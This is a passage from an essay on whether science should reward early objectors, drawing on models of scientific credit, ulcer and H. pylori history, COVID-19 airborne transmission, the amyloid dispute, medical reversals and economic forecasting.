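These problems make it hard to believe that ordinary credit is enough, but they don't show that a bonus would help. When Muldoon and Weisberg let the researchers in their model disagree about how hard the projects were, too many chose the easier project in a population of 500, and too many chose the harder one in a population of 50. A funder would have to know which mistake researchers in a field were making before deciding what to subsidise.

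In *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, Heesen (2019) gives another reason to doubt that extra credit produces the right mixture of bold and cautious researchers. In his model, researchers choose how important a result to aim for and how much risk of failure to accept, and these choices limit how fast they can work. Their expected credit per year is the chance of success multiplied by the importance of the result and the number of projects they complete in a year. Each researcher has one best choice, which depends on their skills and knowledge.

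If a funder pays extra for important results, both cautious and bold researchers become more ambitious. In Heesen's example, when credit rises in proportion to importance, the cautious researcher aims for an importance of 0.38 and the bold one for 0.52. When credit rises with the square of importance, they aim for 0.53 and 0.64. If 30 of every 100 researchers in a field are bold and the field needs 60, it can't get that mixture by paying more for boldness, because both groups will take on riskier projects.

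### The objector who builds nothing

In these models, a researcher can win the prize only by working on a line that succeeds. People who only object get no credit, even if they prove that the main line is hopeless and save nine people years of effort. The lone researcher on the minority line also has a reason to keep such a proof private. If she published it and convinced everyone, the other nine would join her, and her chance of winning the prize would fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

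People who check published results have a similar problem. Romero (2017) points out in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that Strevens's argument assumes the winner has really discovered something. But scientists establish priority by publishing, and referees don't repeat the experiments. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with 11 per cent. Other researchers had cited the failed studies about as often as those that held up.

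Ordinary credit clearly isn't enough for critics and checkers, but opponents of special rewards can accept this and still deny that the date of a criticism should matter. If a field rewarded sound criticism when it appeared, as Schaeffer and colleagues want machine learning conferences to do, critics wouldn't need a second reward for having been early. The best argument for the second reward is that an early objection can prevent more wasted work than a late one, but it does so only if people act on it. A prize awarded after researchers have accepted the objection comes too late to make them act.

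### Reasonable doubts about true claims

In his *Academic Questions* essay on premature claims, Hook argues that scientists usually have good reasons for dismissing a minority view. Other teams may have failed to repeat the result, or the claim may conflict with much of what the field has established. He thinks these reasons remain good even in the rare cases where the claim later proves true.

Suppose 100 people make claims that contradict what their field accepts. Two of the claims are true, but nothing yet distinguishes them from the other 98. The field would miss two discoveries by ignoring all the claims, but it would waste most of its effort if it pursued them all. When the two claims prove true years later, the people who made them will have been lucky, and the colleagues who ignored them will have acted reasonably.

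Fame is a poor guide to such claims, as the case of Linus Pauling and vitamin C shows. Hook also cites Luc Montagnier, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering HIV and later claimed to detect electromagnetic signals from DNA solutions so dilute that they could contain no DNA.

People who propose a prize for being early presumably want to honour good judgement. But an objector who spoke when the evidence was weak was guessing, and a correct guess about an extreme event can even be a sign of poor judgement. If the evidence was strong, the objector deserves credit for presenting it, and the field could have given that credit at the time.

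Hook's defence is easy to abuse, however, because a field can call any claim premature after ignoring it. For example, there was already evidence against the protein chemists who doubted Oswald Avery's result. Enzymes that destroy protein had not stopped DNA extracts from transforming his bacteria, and later work showed that an enzyme that destroys DNA did stop them. Since most geneticists couldn't judge that dispute, we can infer little about the strength of Avery's evidence from their ignoring it. A field should be able to name the missing evidence before it excuses itself on Hook's grounds.

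### Dissent that does damage

Some dissent does more harm than wasting readers' time. The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued in 2015 that dissent can hold a science back, and their main example was attacks on climate science. Climate researchers had to spend time answering unreasonable complaints and demands, and some became reluctant to study certain topics or defend their conclusions as firmly as they thought right.

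Biddle and Leuschner considered dissent harmful to science if it meets four conditions together:

- Wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks established standards.
- The dissenters are less willing to accept risks to producers than risks to the public.
- The two kinds of risk fall mostly on different people.

When a company sells a product that may be toxic, a false alarm loses the company money, but customers' health suffers if they are wrongly told the product is safe. A researcher who demands overwhelming proof of danger protects the company by putting its customers at risk.

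Peter Duesberg's denial that HIV causes AIDS seems to fit, if we count a government's budget among the producers' risks. According to Hook, the South African government avoided considerable spending by following Duesberg's advice, and the people who went without treatment bore the risk. A prize for vindicated dissent could encourage more dissent of this kind. A company that paid for fifty objections to inconvenient findings could expect a few to prove correct, and could then advertise its researchers' prizes, unless the judges also counted the researchers' incorrect objections against them.

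Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann replied, most fully in their 2018 book *The Fight Against Doubt*, that nobody can reliably pick out harmful dissent. Outsiders can seldom establish a critic's motives, and a critic with bad motives may still be right. Competent researchers disagree about which standards a study has to meet, and critics sometimes object to the standards themselves. People also disagree about which consequences are severe, because they value different things. De Melo-Martín and Intemann therefore feared that attempts to discourage harmful dissent would silence useful critics too.

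Their reply is especially strong for a young field such as AI alignment. If a researcher at an AI company argues that warnings about AI are exaggerated, opponents could easily claim that three of the four conditions are met, since a mistake might be disastrous, regulation would cost the company money, and the public would bear much of the harm. The accusation would then depend on whether the research broke established standards, and alignment researchers have few standards that they all accept.

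The same reply raises a problem for prizes. If judges can't identify harmful dissent when it appears, they can't exclude it from the competition until events settle the question, and people like Duesberg can do a lot of damage in the meantime.

### Keeping minority lines alive without judging individuals

A field could instead keep minority lines of research alive long enough to get a fair test, without deciding which dissenters deserve support. A 2007 model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman shows how limited communication might achieve this.

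A hypothetical group of doctors has an old drug that works for exactly half of their patients. A new drug works for 50.1 per cent, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better. In every round, those who are more than 50 per cent confident give it to a batch of patients, and the others use the old one. The doctors then see their own results and those of their contacts, and revise their confidence by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Only results from the new drug are informative, because the doctors already know how well the old one works. If they all return to the old drug, they stop learning and never discover that the new one is better.

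Suppose a batch contains 1,000 patients and the new drug works for only 480 of them. A result at least this bad happens about one time in ten. It cuts by about 15 per cent the odds that the new drug is better, which is enough to make any doctor who was 50 to 54 per cent confident in the drug give it up. If all the doctors see every result, one unlucky batch may end the use of the new drug. If they form a ring in which each hears from two colleagues, only three see the bad batch. The others may keep testing the drug, and their later results can persuade those who gave it up to try it again.

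Zollman compared rings, fully connected groups and an arrangement in between, each with three to ten members, then tried every possible network of six. Better-connected groups agreed sooner but were more often wrong. In 2010 he reported that doctors with extreme starting beliefs, which take more evidence to shift, also protect a group from agreeing too soon. But when doctors with extreme beliefs were also poorly connected, they disagreed indefinitely and never settled on the better drug. Zollman concluded that a field needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends.

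Isolation benefits a group only under narrow conditions. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports at least 10,000 runs of Zollman's simulation for each of many settings. Fewer connections helped only when learning was very hard, with few researchers, small batches and almost no difference between the options. Otherwise they slowed the group down. Misleading results are more common when the difference between the options is small. If the new drug works for 50.1 per cent of patients, about 46 per cent of batches of 1,000 will wrongly suggest that it is worse. If it works for 55 per cent, and the doctors are unsure only whether the figure is 55 or 45, fewer than one batch in a thousand will mislead them.

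Rosenstock and colleagues think the model describes something that might happen in science, but that its results depend too much on its settings to support much advice. Larger studies would also protect the doctors from bad luck, without keeping any of them ignorant of the others' results. Isolation could even be a disadvantage for early objectors, since colleagues who don't hear about each other's results won't hear about each other's objections either.

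Temporary diversity in general has more support than isolation does. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things help groups by keeping their views diverse for a time, including people's reluctance to change their minds and errors in passing on information. But it is hard to know when to stop maintaining that diversity. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that the same mechanisms can delay agreement on a theory that works, and if the theory concerns a medical treatment, the delay harms patients.

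Funders could support unpopular research more directly. The philosopher Jamie Shaw objects that models such as Kitcher's and Strevens's assume that people can predict how research will turn out, and he proposes distributing funds by lottery. Unpopular research would then have a chance of being funded without anyone having to judge its prospects or the researcher's character. Some of the money would go to hopeless projects, as it does now. A lottery might have funded Ida Noddack to look for the lighter elements herself, but it would not have made Fermi's group answer her objection.

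## Medicine: were correct objectors ignored, and for what reasons?

Medicine is useful for checking whether researchers ignore objectors who turn out to be right, because a clinical trial can often settle the dispute. The most famous example is the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers.

### Bacteria and ulcers

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, saw spiral bacteria in a sample from a patient's stomach. Most doctors believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live there. Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, joined him in 1981, and the next year they studied 100 patients. They found the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 patients with ulcers in the duodenum, just below the stomach, and in about 80 per cent of those with stomach ulcers. Warren and Marshall concluded that the bacterium probably caused ulcers, in which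 case antibiotics might cure them.

In the popular story, the medical establishment refused to listen. Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory (2005), in *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, describe its resistance as inevitable when research undermines dogma, and recall that Australia's gastroenterology society rejected Marshall's summary of the findings for its 1983 meeting. The society accepted 59 of the 67 submissions that year, according to the philosopher Paul Thagard (1997) in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*. *The Lancet*'s editor wanted to publish the full study but struggled to find reviewers who agreed it was important. Martin Blaser, an infectious-disease specialist, heard Marshall speak in 1983 and thought he was a madman.

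Even so, other researchers took up the idea quickly. *The Lancet* printed the study in June 1984, five months after receiving it, and at the end of that year Australia's medical research council agreed to fund a trial of antibiotics. Blaser began finding the bacteria in his own patients and became a leading researcher on them. By 1989 scientists had published well over 100 papers on the subject. In his Nobel Foundation autobiography, *Barry J. Marshall*, Marshall lists collaborators in more than a dozen countries and calls reports that he was alone "somewhat exaggerated".

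Thagard's *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (1997) describes microbiologists as much more welcoming of Marshall's work than gastroenterologists, who already attributed ulcers to acid. Marshall presented the work to microbiologists in Brussels in 1983, and their interest made the gastroenterologists take it more seriously. An objector who meets resistance in one field may do better by taking the claim to a neighbouring field whose members can check it and have no stake in the old answer.

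### Did the gastroenterologists have good reasons?

Marshall and Warren had shown in 1984 that the bacteria and ulcers occurred together, but the bacteria might have moved into tissue that was already damaged. Most infected people never get an ulcer. The acid theory also had strong evidence. According to Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, drugs that reduced acid healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, compared with about 30 per cent for a placebo. The theory's main weakness was that the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs.

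Marshall tried to infect pigs and failed, so in 1984 he swallowed a culture of the bacteria himself. Within two weeks he had an inflamed stomach, which showed that the bacteria could cause gastritis, but he did not develop an ulcer. Thagard calls the mid-1980s evidence that the bacteria caused ulcers "meager", and reports that even interested gastroenterologists disliked how hard Marshall pushed the claim before anyone had run careful trials. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall came across as a zealot, and Marshall called Peterson and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia".

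The trial ran from 1985 to 1987. Marshall and his colleagues randomly assigned 100 patients to take either an acid-reducing drug or bismuth, a metal compound that kills the bacteria. Each patient also received either an antibiotic or a placebo. Ulcers healed in 92 per cent of the patients who were free of the bacteria after ten weeks and in 61 per cent of those still infected. Over the following year, ulcers returned in 21 per cent of the patients without the infection and 84 per cent of those with it. The researchers had not randomly assigned which patients lost the infection, so doubters could still suspect that some other difference between the groups explained these results.

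Doubters also pointed out that bismuth might protect the stomach lining directly, and that it darkens the stools, so patients could guess which treatment they were on. An Austrian team answered both objections in 1993 by using two antibiotics without bismuth. Ulcers came back in about 85 per cent of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and in very few of those who also took the antibiotics. In February 1994, an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. Acceptance therefore came ten years after the *Lancet* paper, six years after publication of the first trial, and about one year after the Austrian trial.

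I think this delay was mostly reasonable, but some of the resistance was not. Marshall recalls some critics saying his results could not be true, and others saying nobody could repeat them, when several groups already had. He also lost his post at Royal Perth after presenting the first results in 1982, though he doesn't say the results were the reason. A smaller hospital in Fremantle then hired him and paid for his research.

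Practising doctors took longer than researchers to change. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, reports in *History of Ulcer Diagnosis and Treatment* that in 1995, a year after the panel's recommendation, about 75 per cent of ulcer patients were still being treated mainly with acid-reducing drugs and only 5 per cent got antibiotics. The antibiotics were old and cheap, so no drug company stood to gain much by promoting them. More credit for Marshall would not have fixed this delay. He won a Lasker Award, a top medical prize, in 1995 and shared the Nobel Prize with Warren in 2005.

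### The Greek doctor who was earlier

John Lykoudis is a much stronger example of a correct objector who was ignored. A general practitioner in a small Greek town, he decided in 1958 that ulcers were an infection and began treating them with a pill containing three antibacterial drugs. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966, and the Greek authorities repeatedly refused to approve the pill. In 1968 a medical disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas for distributing and publicising it. He died in 1980, shortly before Marshall and Warren began working together.

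Lykoudis had no evidence of the bacteria themselves. When officials asked which organism he was treating, he suggested several known ones without making a good case for any. His evidence consisted of grateful patients, and Science-Based Medicine points out that many quacks can produce those too. Greek officials had no way to distinguish him from a quack.

Lykoudis's skeptics could have found out whether he was right. In 1967 he proposed that professors at a state hospital treat 50 patients with his pill and 50 in the usual way. He wrote that he could understand their refusing to approve the pill but not their refusing to test it. If his pill cleared the infection in everyone who took it, and ulcers returned at the rates Marshall later found, about 42 of the 50 conventionally treated patients would have relapsed within a year, compared with 10 or 11 of his, so 100 patients would have been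 more than enough to show the difference. The reasons for disbelieving Lykoudis were fairly good, but they didn't justify refusing a cheap trial of a treatment for a common and painful disease.

Historians have also blamed a single mistaken study for the earlier neglect of bacteria. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding none in the stomachs of 1,180 people. He had used a stain that does not show spiral bacteria well, and two researchers he cited had already warned about that stain. In the usual account, his study persuaded everyone else to drop the idea. Kevin Zollman used this as the historical example for his model of doctors testing a new drug, which shows how too much communication can mislead a group.

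In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) tested the account by searching the English-language research on ulcers from the decade before Palmer's paper. They found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Early supporters had blamed the wrong bacteria, and other teams could not repeat their results. From the 1940s, surgeons could treat ulcers fairly well by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Palmer's error probably helped to keep the hypothesis out of favour.

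### Whether COVID-19 was airborne

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that the new coronavirus was not airborne, except during certain medical procedures, and called claims to the contrary misinformation. It said the virus spread through contaminated surfaces and through large droplets that soon fall to the ground. In July, 239 scientists from 32 countries disagreed in an open letter, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020). Lidia Morawska, an air-quality researcher, led the appeal. The signatories included virologists, doctors, building engineers and specialists in how particles move through air, according to a press release from her university, *We ignore COVID-19 airborne spread indoors at our peril* (QUT, 2020).

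They argued that infected people also breathe out particles small enough to float across a room. If so, keeping a metre or two apart would not be enough indoors, and ventilation would matter a great deal. Part of their argument was that a small droplet falls through still air at a speed that rises with the square of its diameter. A droplet 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres, one 10 microns wide takes about eight minutes, and one 100 microns wide takes about six seconds. Health authorities usually treated anything wider than 5 microns as a droplet that would land close by, which is wrong for much of that range.

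The evidence about the virus itself was less complete. Researchers had found its genetic material in tiny airborne droplets, but that does not prove that the droplets could infect anyone. In the laboratory, the virus remained infectious in droplets of this size. The signatories also reasoned from related viruses. In March 2020, a singer at a choir rehearsal in Washington State apparently infected 52 of the other 60 people there, an outbreak that was especially hard to explain by large droplets.

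Scientists who doubted airborne spread had reasons too. Michael Klompas and colleagues argued that month in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that an infected person passed the virus to only two or three others on average and to about 5 per cent of close contacts. Measles, which everyone accepts is airborne, spreads far more easily. But airborne diseases can be less contagious than measles. Tuberculosis, for example, usually takes long exposure to catch. Doctors wrongly attributed it to droplets until an experiment in 1962.

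These arguments could justify uncertainty about how much airborne spread mattered, but not an announcement that it did not happen. The two possible mistakes also differed in the harm they could do. If the objectors were wrong, following their advice would have meant opening some windows and moving some gatherings outdoors unnecessarily, though better masks for hospital staff were scarce and expensive. If they were right, official advice was leaving people exposed in crowded rooms.

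WHO changed its position in stages. After the letter, it conceded that airborne spread was possible. It began to promote ventilation in November 2020 and said in April 2021 that aerosols, meaning particles that float, were important. In December 2021 it used the word "airborne" on one page of its website, 21 months after its original announcement and 17 months after the letter. Some scientists had accepted the claim much earlier. In April 2021, Bazant and Bush (2021) wrote in *A guideline to limit indoor airborne transmission of COVID-19* that inhaled aerosols were now thought to be the main route. But they are a chemical engineer and a mathematician, and people in those fields agreed more readily than hospital infection specialists did.

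Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace the resistance to an earlier objector, the American health official Charles Chapin. For centuries doctors had blamed bad air for diseases that were actually spread by water, insects or unwashed hands. Chapin challenged this view in 1910 and was right about many diseases. But he also judged spread through the air to be very unlikely in general, and his successors turned that judgement into a rule. If the field had rewarded Chapin for his early objection by trusting him on every disease, it would have made the later error worse.

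Morawska and several other prominent objectors co-wrote the paper, so it is partly their own account of being proved right. But WHO's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, conceded the main point when she left in November 2022, telling *Science* that the organisation should have called the virus airborne much earlier, based on the evidence it had.

In 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health agencies changed their terminology. WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) describes diseases like COVID-19 as spreading "through the air". RT Magazine's *WHO Updates Terminology for Airborne Pathogens* explains that the report drops the division between droplets and aerosols and uses the term "infectious respiratory particles" for every size. With this change, the agencies accepted the objectors' physical point. CIDRAP's *Global health groups propose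 new terminology for pathogens* notes that WHO and the CDC were reluctant to say "airborne" well into the pandemic, and that experts added to the confusion by using different definitions.

The objectors received credit unusually fast. *Time* magazine named Morawska one of the 100 most influential people of 2021, and Linsey Marr, an engineer who had studied airborne viruses for years, won a MacArthur Fellowship in 2023. WHO's corrections got much less publicity. Jimenez and colleagues complain that neither WHO nor the CDC drew attention to its changes in press conferences or major campaigns. People who had learned in March 2020 to disinfect their shopping might never have heard that ventilation mattered more.

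### The amyloid dispute

Researchers still disagree about what causes Alzheimer's disease. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed the amyloid cascade hypothesis, which says that a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain and sets off the other damage, including tangles of the protein tau and the death of nerve cells. If they were right, drugs that prevented or removed the build-up should slow the disease.

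The best evidence that amyloid causes Alzheimer's came from genetics, and no rival theory has comparable support. Rare mutations that increase production of amyloid, or of its stickier forms, cause the disease in middle age. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of the gene the body uses to make amyloid, and they usually develop the same brain changes. In 2012 Thorlakur Jonsson and colleagues found that a variant of that gene which reduces amyloid production protects Icelanders who carry it from the disease.

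Critics replied that many people have amyloid in their brains and no dementia. Willem Jansen and colleagues (2015) estimated that the share of people with normal cognition who have amyloid rises from 10 per cent at age 50 to 44 per cent at 90. Early treatments also gave the critics good evidence. Clive Holmes and colleagues (2008) examined the brains of eight deceased patients who had received an experimental vaccine against amyloid. Two had almost no plaques left, but both had still declined to severe dementia. Sarah Ackley and colleagues (2021) combined 14 trials of drugs meant to lower amyloid and found almost no effect on cognition, though several of the drugs had hardly lowered amyloid.

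The critics also complained that supporters of the hypothesis controlled the field. Several told Sharon Begley of the news site STAT that journals and funders had rejected their work for contradicting it (*The maddening saga of how an Alzheimer's 'cabal' thwarted progress toward a cure*, 2019). These accounts are hard to judge without the rejected papers and applications, which may have been rejected because they were weak. Spending is easier to check. Charles Piller reported in *Science* in 2022 that projects mentioning amyloid received about $1.6 billion from the NIH that year, roughly half of its Alzheimer's budget. This overstates how much of the funding went to the hypothesis, because a project can mention amyloid without assuming that the hypothesis is true. Drug development was less concentrated on amyloid by 2025, when only about a fifth of the drugs in trials targeted it.

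### The retracted paper

Piller's article also made a more serious accusation, that somebody had altered images in a 2006 *Nature* paper by Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota. The paper reported that one cluster of amyloid molecules, which they called Aβ*56, caused memory loss in rats. Other researchers cited it about 2,500 times. Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, found the signs of alteration. *Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024, and Lesné was the only author who did not agree to the retraction. Ashe accepted that images had been manipulated but maintained that the conclusions were sound.

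Many people wrongly concluded from this that the whole amyloid hypothesis rested on fraud. The hypothesis was 14 years old when the paper appeared, most of the genetic evidence came from other laboratories, and companies had already tested the vaccine on patients. The drugs that doctors now use do not target Aβ*56. Schrag deserves credit for a precise and correct criticism of one paper, and people who had opposed the hypothesis for other reasons do not share that credit. The case reflects badly on how the field checked its results, because other laboratories had tried and failed to find Aβ*56, but few had published those results.

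### What the amyloid drugs did

Two antibodies that remove amyloid have since produced clearer results. In the main trial of lecanemab, published in 2022, Christopher van Dyck and colleagues followed 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's for 18 months. Patients on the placebo lost 1.66 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, and those on the drug lost 1.21, a difference of 27 per cent. If decline is steady, the placebo group reached a loss of 1.21 points after about 13 months, so the drug delayed the disease by around five months. In 2023 John Sims and colleagues reported a difference of 0.7 points, or 29 per cent, for donanemab in a trial with 1,736 people.

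Both drugs removed most of the plaques, but patients continued to get worse. The drugs can also make the brain swell or bleed. Scans showed swelling in 13 per cent of patients on lecanemab and 24 per cent on donanemab, usually without symptoms, and the researchers attributed three deaths to donanemab. Doctors disagree about whether patients notice such a small benefit. By several estimates, a change must be at least one point to matter to a patient.

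Two large trials are now evidence against critics who said that amyloid has nothing to do with Alzheimer's disease or that removing it would never help. Other critics said that removing it would not stop the disease and that the field should have funded other approaches more generously, and they look right so far. A record of their predictions would have separated the two groups, because "no amyloid-clearing drug will slow decline" and "no such drug will halt it" are different forecasts.

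Supporters of the hypothesis explain the modest results by saying that treatment starts too late. In a first test of this explanation, Reisa Sperling and colleagues (2023) gave another antibody, solanezumab, to people who had amyloid but no symptoms. After four and a half years, the treated group had declined as much as the placebo group. But solanezumab does not clear existing plaques, so trials of lecanemab and donanemab in people without symptoms are a much fairer test. Supporters should be willing to say in advance what result would count against the hypothesis.

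The critics' own research has had mixed results too. Ruth Itzhaki has argued since the early 1990s that a herpes virus contributes to Alzheimer's, and for years she had trouble getting funding. In 2025 a trial in 120 patients found that an antiviral drug did not slow their decline. The same year, Markus Eyting and colleagues studied people in Wales, where eligibility for a shingles vaccine had depended on date of birth. Those who received the vaccine were about 20 per cent less likely to be diagnosed with dementia over seven years. Shingles comes from a different herpes virus, so this result supports the general idea that viruses contribute to dementia more than it supports Itzhaki's specific claim. Another alternative, the diabetes and weight-loss drug semaglutide, failed to slow Alzheimer's in two large trials that reported in November 2025.

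Amyloid would be a very awkward case for a committee that wanted to reward early objectors. More than thirty years after Hardy and Higgins's paper, the evidence supports both a causal role for amyloid and the complaint that the field expected too much from removing it.

### How often medicine reverses itself

To estimate how often objectors are right, it is better to count how many accepted treatments failed, out of all those tested in some period, than to look at famous disputes. Vinay Prasad and colleagues did this in *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), for which they read all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 were about a medical practice, and 363 tested one that doctors already used. The researchers counted a practice as reversed if the study found it no better than doing less, or than what had come before it.

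| Result for the established practice | Studies | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed | 146 | 40% |
| Confirmed | 138 | 38% |
| Inconclusive | 79 | 22% |

The reversed practices included hormone therapy to prevent heart disease in women after menopause, and stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, for many people with stable heart disease. Someone who had objected to all 363 practices without knowing anything about them would have been right 40 per cent of the time, or 51 per cent if we leave out the inconclusive studies. A critic of common treatments in those years could therefore be right about half the time without being especially perceptive. Those odds are much better than Ernest Hook would give somebody who contradicts well-established science.

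Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) extended the work in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They reviewed more than 3,000 randomised trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and identified 396 reversals, about 13 per cent. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 40 per cent, which is a share only of the studies that tested accepted practices. The 3,000 trials also include tests of new treatments, which cannot reverse an accepted practice.

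Neither number measures the share of all medical practices that do not work. Researchers run expensive trials mainly on practices that somebody already doubts, not on ones like setting broken legs. Leading journals may also prefer reversals to confirmations because reversals are more surprising. Both effects would make the 40 per cent too high for medicine in general, though it may be roughly right for the practices that people seriously question.

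The studies also did not look for the objectors. Some reversed practices probably had vocal critics, and others may have been overturned by trials whose organisers expected to confirm them. To assess the critics' track record, somebody would have to find the people who criticised each of the 363 practices in print before its trial, and check whether they had also criticised the 138 that held up. As far as I know, nobody has done this.

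Still, the reversals support Lykoudis's demand for a test. If about half of the questioned practices fail when researchers get a clear answer, they can expect a trial to be useful whether or not the critic has good judgement, so they don't have to settle that question before funding one.

### When a leading scientist dies

Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. They used similarities between papers to map the small subfields each had worked in, then compared these with the subfields of similar eminent scientists who had not died.

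After a star died, their former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in those subfields than expected from the comparison. Scientists who had never worked with the star, many of them new to the subfield, published 8 to 9 per cent more. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

This is good evidence that leading scientists can discourage outsiders, as Bernard Barber suspected in 1961. Azoulay and his colleagues think outsiders often stay away because they do not want to challenge a star in the star's own field. The stars do not seem to keep them out mainly by blocking papers and grants, since very few stars were journal editors or sat on the relevant grant committees when they died. Outsiders were also less likely to enter the field when the star's collaborators formed a close group or held influential positions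 themselves.

The study provides much less evidence about whether the outsiders were right. Citations show that a paper was influential, but it may still be wrong, and many of the newcomers were probably working on new questions and had no objection to the star's views. The result therefore can't be used to estimate the share of objectors who were correct. It does suggest that a count of published objections will miss some potential ones, because the people who might have made them chose another subject. A prize for vindicated critics would not reach those people, but a grant reserved for newcomers to a subfield might, and funders could offer it while the star is still alive.

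## Economics: does one correct warning show good judgement?

Economists can't rerun a financial crisis to find out who understood it, but many of them publish dated forecasts of the same few numbers every year. When one of them predicts a crash or a surge in inflation that the others missed, anyone can look up how accurate that person's other forecasts were.

### Bold forecasts and average accuracy

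In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, the management researchers Denrell and Fang (2010) concluded that a correct forecast of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They reason that because all forecasters see imperfect evidence, someone who sees a very alarming sign should assume that part of it is noise and forecast something closer to normal. Forecasters who overreact by taking the sign at face value make extreme forecasts more often, so they also make more of the ones that come true.

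An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose inflation typically strays about one point from its normal level (a standard deviation of one point), and each forecaster's evidence is also off by about one point. The best forecast is then half the deviation the evidence suggests. If the evidence points to inflation three points above normal, a careful forecaster predicts 1.5 points above normal and an overreacting one predicts three. In a period when inflation is actually three points above normal, about 69 per cent of the overreacting forecasters will have predicted at least 2.5 points, compared with only 2 per cent of the careful ones, who would have needed evidence pointing to five. Over all periods, though, the overreacting forecasters' average squared error is twice as large.

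Denrell and Fang tested the idea on a *Wall Street Journal* survey that asked about 50 economists for forecasts every six months. Fang told the podcast Freakonomics that she had audited seven consecutive surveys, and that the people who correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. One analyst got six extreme forecasts right, more than anyone else, but had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5 per cent on average, compared with 17.4 per cent for the other experts, according to a 2013 interview with Denrell, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate forecaster in the last survey and one of the few who expected high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous surveys.

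The two researchers also ran two laboratory experiments, with similar results. Participants whose wild bets succeeded were on average the worst predictors, and other people remembered them for their successes. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* quotes Denrell as saying that the wild predictions came from people with a high tolerance for risk and for being nonconformist. The experiments are useful because economists outside the laboratory may have other reasons to be bold, such as wanting to appear on television.

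The survey evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. A hostile review on the investment blog Daily Speculations points out that the data ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005. It also reports that Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20 per cent above or below the average prediction, and found a correlation of 0.53 between correct extreme forecasts and average error. The reviewer objects that people who often stray far from the average will naturally have larger errors. This is true, but Denrell and Fang explain their result the same way. A bigger problem is that the events were mild. If economists on average expected inflation of 2.5 per cent, anything above 3 per cent counted as extreme, and the period included no financial crisis. Average error also doesn't measure how useful a forecaster is, since a client who fears a crash might accept many small mistakes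 from somebody who could reliably predict one.

Denrell goes further in the interview, saying that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all. His later work is more careful. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022) explain in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* that a success is good evidence of ability when able people are much more likely to succeed than others. If half of able people succeed, but only 5 per cent of an equally large group of less able people do, then 91 per cent of those who succeed are able. In the inflation example the reverse is true, since overreacting forecasters are about 30 times as likely as careful ones to predict the surge.

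Denrell and colleagues also work out when an early setback makes a later success more impressive. In one of their examples, people who fail lose resources, and hardly any of the less able recover. Someone who fails and then succeeds has an 87 per cent chance of being one of the more able, compared with 64 per cent for someone who succeeds twice, because early success brings resources that help weaker people succeed again. They found a similar pattern in Canadian ice hockey. Among players who reached the top professional league, those the junior league had passed over scored more points than those it had selected. This gives a field some reason to admire researchers who get results from a rejected line of work without money or support. There is much less reason to admire people who only issue warnings, because repeating a warning takes few resources.

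### Counting the false alarms

A field can mistake recklessness for foresight if it judges forecasters by one correct warning. Suppose 100 people forecast financial crashes. Ten are reckless and predict a crash 60 per cent of the time, whatever the evidence. The other 90 are careful, but crashes are hard to foresee, so each predicts only 10 per cent of those that occur. When a crash comes, six reckless forecasters and nine careful ones will, on average, have predicted it. The reckless make up 40 per cent of the forecasters who were right, though they are only 10 per cent of the group.

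A second correct call makes it even more likely that a forecaster is reckless. If each forecaster's calls are independent from one crash to the next, on average 3.6 reckless forecasters and 0.9 careful ones will be right both times, so four in five of the people with two correct calls are reckless. Denrell also said in the interview that even two successful bold predictions were more likely to be a fluke.

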